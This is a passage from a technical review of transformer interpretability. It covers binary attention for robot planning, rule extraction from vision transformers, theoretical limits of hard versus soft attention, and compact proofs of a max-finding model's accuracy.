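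The network gives each block a symbol of four bits. Each of four attention heads also gives every ordered pair of blocks a weight of 0 or 1. A head passes information about block 2 into the prediction for block 1 only when its weight from block 1 to block 2 is 1. The weight in the opposite direction can be different, so a head could represent "on top of" without also representing the reverse.

Softmax would be a poor way to compute such weights. It makes relations compete for a total of 1, and it has to hand out that total even when no relation holds. Ahmetoglu and colleagues use a sigmoid instead, which converts each score *s* separately into 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−s</sup>). Here is what the two functions do with a block's scores for three other blocks:

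| Scores | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3.5, −5 (related to two blocks) | 0.62, 0.38, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.01 |
| −5, −4, −6 (related to none) | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.00 |

Softmax weights must sum to one, so rounding them would lose one of the two relations in the first row and add a false one in the second. The sigmoid gets both rows right. The same constraint leads some language-model heads to put most of their attention on the first token.

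The sigmoid's output still has to become 0 or 1, so the network uses a two-option version of the Gumbel-softmax method that trains Transformer Programs:

$$\alpha=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{s+g-g'}{\tau}\right)$$

where *g* and *g′* are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution and τ is the temperature. At a low temperature, a score of 4 gives a value near 1 in about 98 per cent of draws, while a score of 0 does so in half of them. Very large scores make the choice reliable but leave the sigmoid almost flat, so training gets little signal.

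The table shows the average prediction error in centimetres, summed over three directions for the pick-up and three for the release. The first model has no attention, and the second applies ordinary attention to the blocks' binary symbols.

| Blocks | No attention | Ordinary attention | Binary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.22 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 2.55 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
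| 2 to 4 | 2.38 | 1.86 | 1.35 |

Binary attention had the lowest error in every row, but this doesn't show that binary relations predict better than graded ones, because the models compute their attention weights from different inputs. The model with ordinary attention uses the binary symbols, which have lost most of the detail about position, while the new model uses the original positions. Graded sigmoid weights computed from the original positions would have been a fairer comparison, and might have done at least as well.

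Ahmetoglu and colleagues then plotted when each relation was active. One of the four was active only for blocks aligned along one axis of the table, which mostly meant blocks in the same stack. The other three were active for a wide range of positions and types, and the researchers suggest that they may matter less. They may, but a relation can affect the predictions even if it is hard to describe. Setting each head's weights to 0 in turn would show which relations the predictions depend on. The weights control which blocks contribute to a prediction, but a further network turns those contributions into movements, and nobody has translated that network into rules.

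### From relations to plans

In *Symbolic Manipulation Planning with Discovered Object and Relational Predicates*, Ahmetoglu, Oztop and Ugur (2024) used such relations to plan. They trained a similar network with three relations and one bit per object. To keep the training signal from vanishing, they rescaled the inputs and weights of the layers that produce binary values. They then wrote rules in PDDL, a language that describes each action by the conditions it needs and the changes it causes. Standard planning software can search these rules for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

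The rules come from 160,000 recorded actions. The trained network converts the scene before and after each action into symbols. The method then groups actions that differ only in which objects are involved. For example, it groups putting block 3 on block 1 with putting block 2 on block 3 if the corresponding blocks have the same symbols and relations. If actions in a group had different results, the rule keeps only the most common result. So if a stack stood in 60 cases and fell in 40, the planner would always predict that it stands.

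The method also considers only the blocks named in the action and those touching them, and it discards any rule with fewer than 50 examples. When setting a goal, Ahmetoglu and colleagues removed relations between blocks that do not touch, because spurious relations could prevent the planner from finding a plan.

The effects in these rules come from what happened in the recorded scenes, not from the movements that the network predicts. If the network wrongly predicted that a stack would fall, the effect in the rule would still be that it stands, provided such stacks usually stood in the recorded scenes. The rules therefore describe the robot's world using the network's symbols, and they can be good for planning without being faithful to the network's predictions.

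The network had a lower error for single actions than the one with ordinary attention (3.21 centimetres against 4.47), but their errors over sequences of actions did not differ significantly. Its plans were still significantly better on randomly generated problems, where success meant that every block ended within 5 centimetres of its goal. This is probably because a planner can use relations of 0 and 1 directly, whereas ordinary attention leaves them implicit in the network's weights. The planner also solved a problem with eight blocks, although the network was trained on no more than four.

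### Logic programs on top of a vision transformer

*Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) extracts rules that classify whole images. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and treats them as tokens. An additional token gathers information from all the squares through attention, and a final layer uses that token's vector to classify the image. Padalkar and Gupta replace this final layer with 128 outputs between 0 and 1, meant to detect visual concepts.

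They train the network to give similar outputs for images of the same class, to keep the outputs close to 0 or 1, and to keep most of them at 0, an idea borrowed from sparse autoencoders. They then round the outputs and pass them to a rule-learning algorithm. For pictures of bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, it produced three rules, shown here in simpler notation:

```
bedroom(X)  ← bed1(X)
bathroom(X) ← not water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1(X)
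kitchen(X)  ← refrigerator2(X)
```

The system tries the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first that applies. An image with no bed and none of the listed kitchen items is therefore a bathroom, which is reasonable only because there are just three classes. The table compares the system with a standard vision transformer on seven sets of images:

| Images | Standard network (%) | With rules (%) | Number of rules |
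|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of room | 99 | 100 | 2 |
| Three types of room | 98 | 99 | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97 | 99 | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91 | 98 | 5 |
| Five types of room | 90 | 98 | 5 |
| Ten types of room | 76 | 94 | 10 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99 | 98 | 43 |
| Average | 92.86 | 98.00 | 10.14 |

Padalkar and Gupta report this as a gain of 5.14 per cent, meaning percentage points. Half of the gain comes from the set with ten room types. The rules may not be responsible, because the new system was also trained differently, to explicitly group images of the same class together. Putting an ordinary classifier on the retrained network would show how much the rules improve or reduce performance.

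The rules are exactly faithful to the new system's final decision because they make it; the retrained network has no classifier of its own. They are not faithful to the standard network, as the accuracy gain shows. On the ten types of room, the new system was right for 94 per cent of images and the standard network for 76 per cent. The new system was therefore right where the standard network was wrong on at least 18 per cent of images. The two could agree on at most 82 per cent, which is below the 90 per cent that Huang and colleagues require before they call a program faithful. Padalkar and Gupta did not measure this agreement. They aimed to build a better classifier that people can inspect, not to explain the old one.

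Even in the new system, the rules cover only the last step. There is roughly one rule for each class and nearly as many detectors, which suggests that a detector often responds to a whole class instead of a concept within it. A rule such as "kitchen if the kitchen detector is on" is short because the network has already done the classifying. The rules also don't describe what any attention head does. Attention gathers the information that the detectors use, and attention maps help to name the detectors.

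The detectors' names are the least reliable part. To label a detector, an algorithm takes the ten images that activate it most, finds where the network attends in them, and chooses the marked objects that overlap most with those areas. The "bed" detector responded consistently to beds, but Padalkar and Gupta found that the other two detectors in the room rules responded to mixtures of features. Someone could follow the kitchen rule correctly and wrongly conclude that the system had recognised a refrigerator. Covering the refrigerator in a kitchen picture and checking whether the detector switches off would test that name directly.

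## What is lost when soft attention is made hard

Most of the tests so far ran a discrete rule on sample inputs and counted disagreements. Two kinds of mathematical result help predict those disagreements. One bounds the error from hardening a head, which means replacing its soft attention with hard attention. The other describes what networks with hard attention can compute.

Hardening attention can lose the sizes of the weights, the gap between the largest weight and the second largest, the number of positions that shared a property, and the sum of many small contributions. Whether a rule can keep this information depends on the language it is written in.

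### A guarantee that weakens with length

Suppose that a head chooses among *n* positions and that the highest score leads every other score by at least *g*. After softmax, each of the other *n* − 1 positions gets at most *e*<sup>−g</sup> times the weight of the top one. Since the weights sum to one,

$$w_{\text{top}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-g}}$$

The soft and hard outputs differ by at most the remaining weight, 1 − *w*<sub>top</sub>, times the largest distance between any two values. With a lead of 5 and values between 0 and 1, the limits are

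| Positions | Top weight at least | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The same lead guarantees much less on a long input. To keep the top weight at 0.94, the lead would have to grow to about 7.4 for 100 positions and 9.7 for 1,000. The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which every other position trails by exactly 5 and has the most distant value. A real head may do far better, so measuring the leads on actual inputs is worthwhile.

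However, the leads cannot keep growing if the scores stay within a fixed range. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) uses the fact that if every score lies between −*A* and *A*, no weight among *n* positions can exceed *e*<sup>2A</sup>/(*n* − 1). If *A* is 5 and there are a million positions, the top one gets at most about 2 per cent of the attention. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that sharp attention requires large parameters, and proposes adjusting the temperature according to how spread out the attention is. Setting the temperature to zero would guarantee sharpness, but large transformers tend to train poorly that way.

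The guarantee is much better if the scores fall steadily with distance from the top position. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) proved a bound for this case that does not depend on input length. If the score drops by at least 5 with every step away, the other weights shrink so fast that the top position keeps at least 98.7 per cent of the attention. A head that attends to the previous position can have scores like this. A head that attends to a matching word usually can't, because near-matches may appear anywhere in the input.

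Errors also pass from layer to layer. If the vectors entering a layer are already off by ε, then Yang, Chiang and colleagues bound the error leaving it by a multiple of

$$n\,e^{-g/\tau}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}$$

where τ is the temperature and the multiple depends on the size of the parameters and inputs. Lowering the temperature shrinks the first term, which comes from the layer's own softness, but enlarges the second, which comes from earlier layers. They balance the two and show that a soft network can approximate a hard one as closely as one likes, though the constants grow exponentially with the number of layers. Rule extraction goes from soft to hard instead, but the distance between the two networks is the same in either direction.

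Hardening can discard information about how strongly a head attends to a position, even when the resulting error is small. A head that gives its top position 60 per cent of the attention in one text and 98 per cent in another gives it 100 per cent in both after hardening. A later component that used this difference as a sign of confidence can no longer do so. A rule that names only the selected position cannot record the share of attention it received. D-RASP can record it because its programs keep the softmax, but readers must then interpret tables of real numbers.

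### When two positions almost tie

The bound is weakest when the lead is close to zero. Suppose two positions have scores of 2.01 and 2.00 and values of 1 and 0. Soft attention gives them weights of 0.5025 and 0.4975, so the output is 0.5025. The hard output is 1. If a slight change in an earlier layer swaps the two scores, the soft output falls only to 0.4975, while the hard output falls to 0, the largest change possible with these values.

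Exact ties need a convention, such as choosing the most recent of the tied positions. Soft attention can follow this convention only if something separates the scores. Yang, Chiang and colleagues replace each score *s*<sub>j</sub> with

$$2gn\left(s_j+\frac{j}{2n}\right)=2gn\,s_j+g\,j$$

so that each later position gains *g* over the one before it. The factor of *n* keeps this bonus from overriding real differences between scores, which they assume are at least 1. They used the device to show that soft attention can imitate any masked network whose heads each select one position, provided that the temperature falls in proportion to 1/*n* or the position information grows with *n*. An ordinary trained network may have neither, in which case it blends positions that the extracted rule treats as a clear choice.

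A rule language that requires one answer cannot represent a near-tie. A probabilistic language can return both candidates with their shares, as in the logic program that Colamonaco and colleagues ran on playing cards whose identities were uncertain. A simpler option is to mark the rule as unreliable whenever the top candidate's lead falls below some minimum, which at least identifies the inputs on which the rule may be wrong.

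### Why selecting one position cannot decide a majority

In the majority task, a network reads a string of bits and outputs whether it contains at least as many 1s as 0s. A single soft head can compute the share of 1s by attending equally to every position, and a later component checks whether this share is at least one half. For 10110, the share is 0.6, so the answer is yes.

All the scores in this head are equal, so the lead is 0 and the bound guarantees a top weight of only 1/*n*. If the hardened head breaks the tie by taking the leftmost position, it returns the first bit, which happens to be the right answer for 10110 but is wrong for 10000.

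Choosing better scores would not help on long inputs. Hahn proved that for any hard-attention network, one can fix a small share of the input so that the attention goes to those symbols. The output then depends on at most *c* of the remaining symbols, where *c* does not grow with the length of the input. If the input has 1,000 bits, fixing 100 is enough, and *c* is 20, then the other 880 bits have no effect on the output. The answer should be yes if those 880 bits are all 1s and no if they are all 0s, but the network gives the same answer in both cases.

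Hahn used this argument for parity, where flipping any one bit changes the correct answer, and for brackets with unlimited nesting. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) showed more generally, in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, that a network whose heads each select one position can only recognise languages in a class called AC<sup>0</sup>. These are the languages recognised by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates that have a fixed number of layers and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Mathematicians had shown in 1984 that parity and majority lie outside this class.

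These results apply to inputs of unlimited length. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, a transformer could make no mistakes, though it may need more layers, more heads or larger parameters as the maximum rises. The theorems therefore rule out a single fixed hard-attention program that computes majority at every length, but not one that does so for strings of up to 50 bits.

### What hard attention can express

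Hard attention works well when a single position can determine the answer. To check that a string contains only 1s, a head can look for a 0 and reject the string if it finds one. Yao and colleagues proved that a hard-attention network can also recognise balanced brackets with limited nesting, using one more layer than the maximum nesting depth.

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) shows which languages one common design can recognise. Each head selects one position and can look only to the left or only to the right of its own, and the network has no other information about order. These networks recognise exactly the star-free languages, which can be defined from single symbols using "or", "not" and "followed by", without an operator for repetition.

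Strings that repeat ab, such as ababab, form a star-free language despite the repetition, because one can describe them by what they lack. They do not start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. Strings made of an even number of a's do not form a star-free language, because no single description of this kind separates even numbers from odd at every length.

To prove the result, Yang, Chiang and Angluin translated networks into B-RASP, a version of RASP with only true-or-false values, and back. They then translated B-RASP into linear temporal logic, whose formulas can express statements such as "every symbol since the last # has been a b". Any hard-attention network of this kind therefore has an exact symbolic program. However, one step that simplifies the form of these programs can make them exponentially longer, so an exact program is not always readable. The guarantee covers only the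 hardened network, which may already differ from the soft one.

### Recovering counts by averaging

Another form of hard attention splits its weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score. In the majority task every position ties, so this version returns the share of 1s, as the soft head did. Hao and colleagues cite this task and balanced brackets of a single type as languages that averaging attention can recognise but attention to a single position cannot. Hard attention therefore fails the majority task when it has to choose one position, not because it is discrete.

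*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) proves that networks with averaging attention are also limited. With floating-point numbers, they stay within TC<sup>0</sup>, which adds majority gates to the circuits of AC<sup>0</sup>.

C-RASP suits this kind of counting. As *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) defines it, a program can count the positions so far that satisfy a condition, add counts and compare them. The majority program takes three lines:

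```
ones(i)  := # [j ≤ i] Q1(j)
zeros(i) := # [j ≤ i] Q0(j)
yes(i)   := zeros(i) ≤ ones(i)
```

Here `Q1(j)` is true if position *j* holds a 1. The answer for the whole string is the value of the last line at the last position. For the string 01100, the program gives

| Position | Bit | ones | zeros | yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | false |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | true |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | true |
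| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | true |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | false |

An attention head would compare the shares, here 2/5 and 3/5, and get the same result. If a program needs the count itself, Yang, Chiang and colleagues add a second head that attends to the position whose number equals the count. For a share of 3/5, the count is 3, so the second head attends to position 3.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) describes C-RASP as equivalent to a temporal logic with counting, in which "there is an earlier a" becomes "the number of earlier a's is at least 1". Whether counts are lost therefore depends on the rule language, since C-RASP can express majority but B-RASP cannot. Similarly, Datalog needed inequalities between variables to match a model that required two separate paths.

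The margins still shrink as the input grows. In a string of 101 bits with 51 ones, the shares of ones and zeros are 0.505 and 0.495. Hahn proved that under soft attention, if the network's other operations are smooth, changing one symbol changes the output by an amount proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the input length. A soft network's answers to such questions become less certain as inputs get longer, whereas a C-RASP program's answers remain equally definite at every length.

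In theory, hardening attention can also destroy a transformer's ability to recognise parity. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a soft-attention transformer that recognises parity perfectly, and uses layer normalisation to keep its confidence high on long strings. The loss hardly matters in practice, because transformers fail to learn parity from examples anyway.

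### When computers round the weights

The soft networks in many of these theorems compute with unlimited precision, or with precision that grows with the input. Real networks can represent only a fixed set of numbers, so a weight below the smallest positive one becomes zero. If that number were 0.001, a head that spread its attention equally over 10,000 positions would give each a weight of 0.0001, which would round to zero.

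Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, worked out what soft attention can do under this restriction. Their transformers have no position information, and each position attends only to earlier ones. These networks recognise exactly the languages definable with a single temporal operator, "at some earlier position", so they are weaker than the hard-attention networks of Yang, Chiang and Angluin, which can also express "since".

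Rounding complicates even a check for whether an a has appeared earlier. A head can attend equally to all earlier a's, but if there are too many, their weights round to zero and the output is wrongly "no". Li and Cotterell add a second layer that attends only to the a's where the first head's output was still "yes". There are never too many of these, so combining the two layers' outputs with "or" gives the right answer at any length.

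These soft networks cannot check at every length whether a string just repeats ab, as ababab does. The string abbab breaks the pattern only because two b's are adjacent, so a network has to compare neighbouring symbols to catch such errors. The condition "at some earlier position" cannot single out the neighbouring symbol, but a hard head that attends to the nearest position on the left can. Predicting the next symbol in a valid string, as Huang and colleagues' networks did, is easier. Hard networks can also recognise brackets with limited nesting, which these soft networks cannot. Hardening can therefore add an ability as well as remove one, which fits the earlier result that one-hot attention improved accuracy on deeply nested brackets.

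In Li and Cotterell's experiments, trained transformers made no errors on longer strings from languages that, according to the theory, they can recognise. On other languages, they made errors with every learning rate and random initialisation tried. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) gives a similar exact description of what heads that see only the last *k* positions can express. It also notes that with rounding, even the order in which a computer adds softmax's terms can change the result.

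Fixed precision also rules out the majority program. The part of C-RASP that remains, which Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues call C-RASP<sub>+</sub>, can compare a count with a fixed number but not with another count. For strings of up to 50 bits, one could still express majority as a list of 26 cases of the form "at most *k* zeros and at least *k* ones", one for each *k* from 0 to 25. The list grows with the maximum length, and no finite list covers every length.

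A richer rule language can be useful even when it expresses nothing new, because it can express some things more briefly. C-RASP<sub>+</sub> defines the same languages as the logic with only "at some earlier position". But as Zetzsche and colleagues point out, that logic needs 1,000 nested operators to describe a string of 1,000 a's, and translating the formula gives a transformer with 1,000 layers. A language with counting can instead compare the number of a's with 1,000.

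### Proofs as a measure of what an account leaves out

The theorems establish what some network could compute, but they don't measure how much a particular network loses through a particular simplification. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured that loss by using an account of how a network works to prove a minimum for its accuracy. The more the account leaves out, the lower the minimum tends to be.

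Each of 151 small transformers was trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models had one attention head, no per-position network and no layer normalisation, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The explanation being tested was that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 raised its score by about 1.24 on average, which multiplies its attention relative to the others by 3.4. If the three other numbers are all one below the largest, the largest gets 53 per cent of the attention. If they are all four below, it gets 98 per cent. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is therefore a close description when the largest number is well above the others.

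A proof here consists of a general argument and a calculation on the network's weights. Gross and colleagues approximate its length by the number of arithmetic operations. Wherever the account doesn't specify what the network does, the proof has to assume the worst. Four of their 102 strategies show the trade-off:

| What the proof does | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
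| Checks attention and copying as separate parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treats all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also bounds small errors in the scores cheaply | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof saves so much computation because a head's output is a weighted average. If the network is right on inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on inputs that mix them. The fourth proof takes about as much computation as the third because it still checks the copying part in full and only reduces the work for the attention part.

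A guarantee of 70.2 per cent means that the account is not detailed enough to rule out errors on the other 30 per cent of inputs, not that it is wrong on them. The guarantee does still vary with faithfulness. Among proofs of the same kind, it tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores came closer to depending only on the size of the number.

Part of the loss comes from inputs in which a smaller number is close to the largest. When the head attends only to the largest number, the right answer usually scores at least 7 points more than any other. A smaller number can raise a wrong answer's score by about 43 points if it gets all the attention. If it is one below the largest, it gets about a third as much attention as the largest, so it can raise the score by around 13 points, which could change the answer. If it is three below, it can raise the score by only about 1 point. The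 shorter proofs therefore cover only inputs in which the largest number is far enough ahead, which leaves out about 6.9 per cent of inputs.

### Small errors without a known pattern

The fall from 70.2 to 31.6 per cent has a different cause. The network's table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Its dominant pattern is that larger numbers get higher scores, and this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, and what remained looks like noise.

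In the network they studied most closely, two entries in the same row of this remainder differ by at most 1.85. Before the usual scaling, raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score, so the remainder is too small to reverse even neighbouring numbers. But finding the figure of 1.85 means multiplying out all four matrices, which is the expensive step that a short proof has to avoid. Cheaper methods give much larger limits:

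| How the proof limits the remainder | Limit | In steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Combine the matrices one after another, assuming the worst each time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The numbers run only from 0 to 63, so an error of 390 steps would allow the head to attend to anything.

The limits that take little compute are so high because they are calculated as if the error in each matrix lined up with the error in the next. In the simpler case of addition, a hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 0.1 if their signs are random. Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless because they know of no short description that would show why the errors don't line up.

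"Structureless" may be slightly too strong. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four matrices with random ones of similar size, the largest difference was about 1.31, so the real value of 1.85 is well above chance. The errors were larger for larger numbers. They suggest this is because a large maximum tends to have a larger gap below it, so noise does less harm.

Such contributions can seem irrelevant in an experiment but still matter in a proof. When the researchers set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent, so that part would count as irrelevant in a replacement test. But a proof has to allow for the worst combination of everything it leaves out, and the number of combinations grows with the number of layers.

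A richer rule language does not recover this loss the way C-RASP recovers counts. A program could list all 4,096 entries of the score table, but that would copy the network's table without explaining it. Any short program has to leave out the remainder unless someone finds a pattern in it. Gross and colleagues propose reasoning about how errors typically add up instead of about the worst case, which would give a weaker guarantee but might extend to larger networks.
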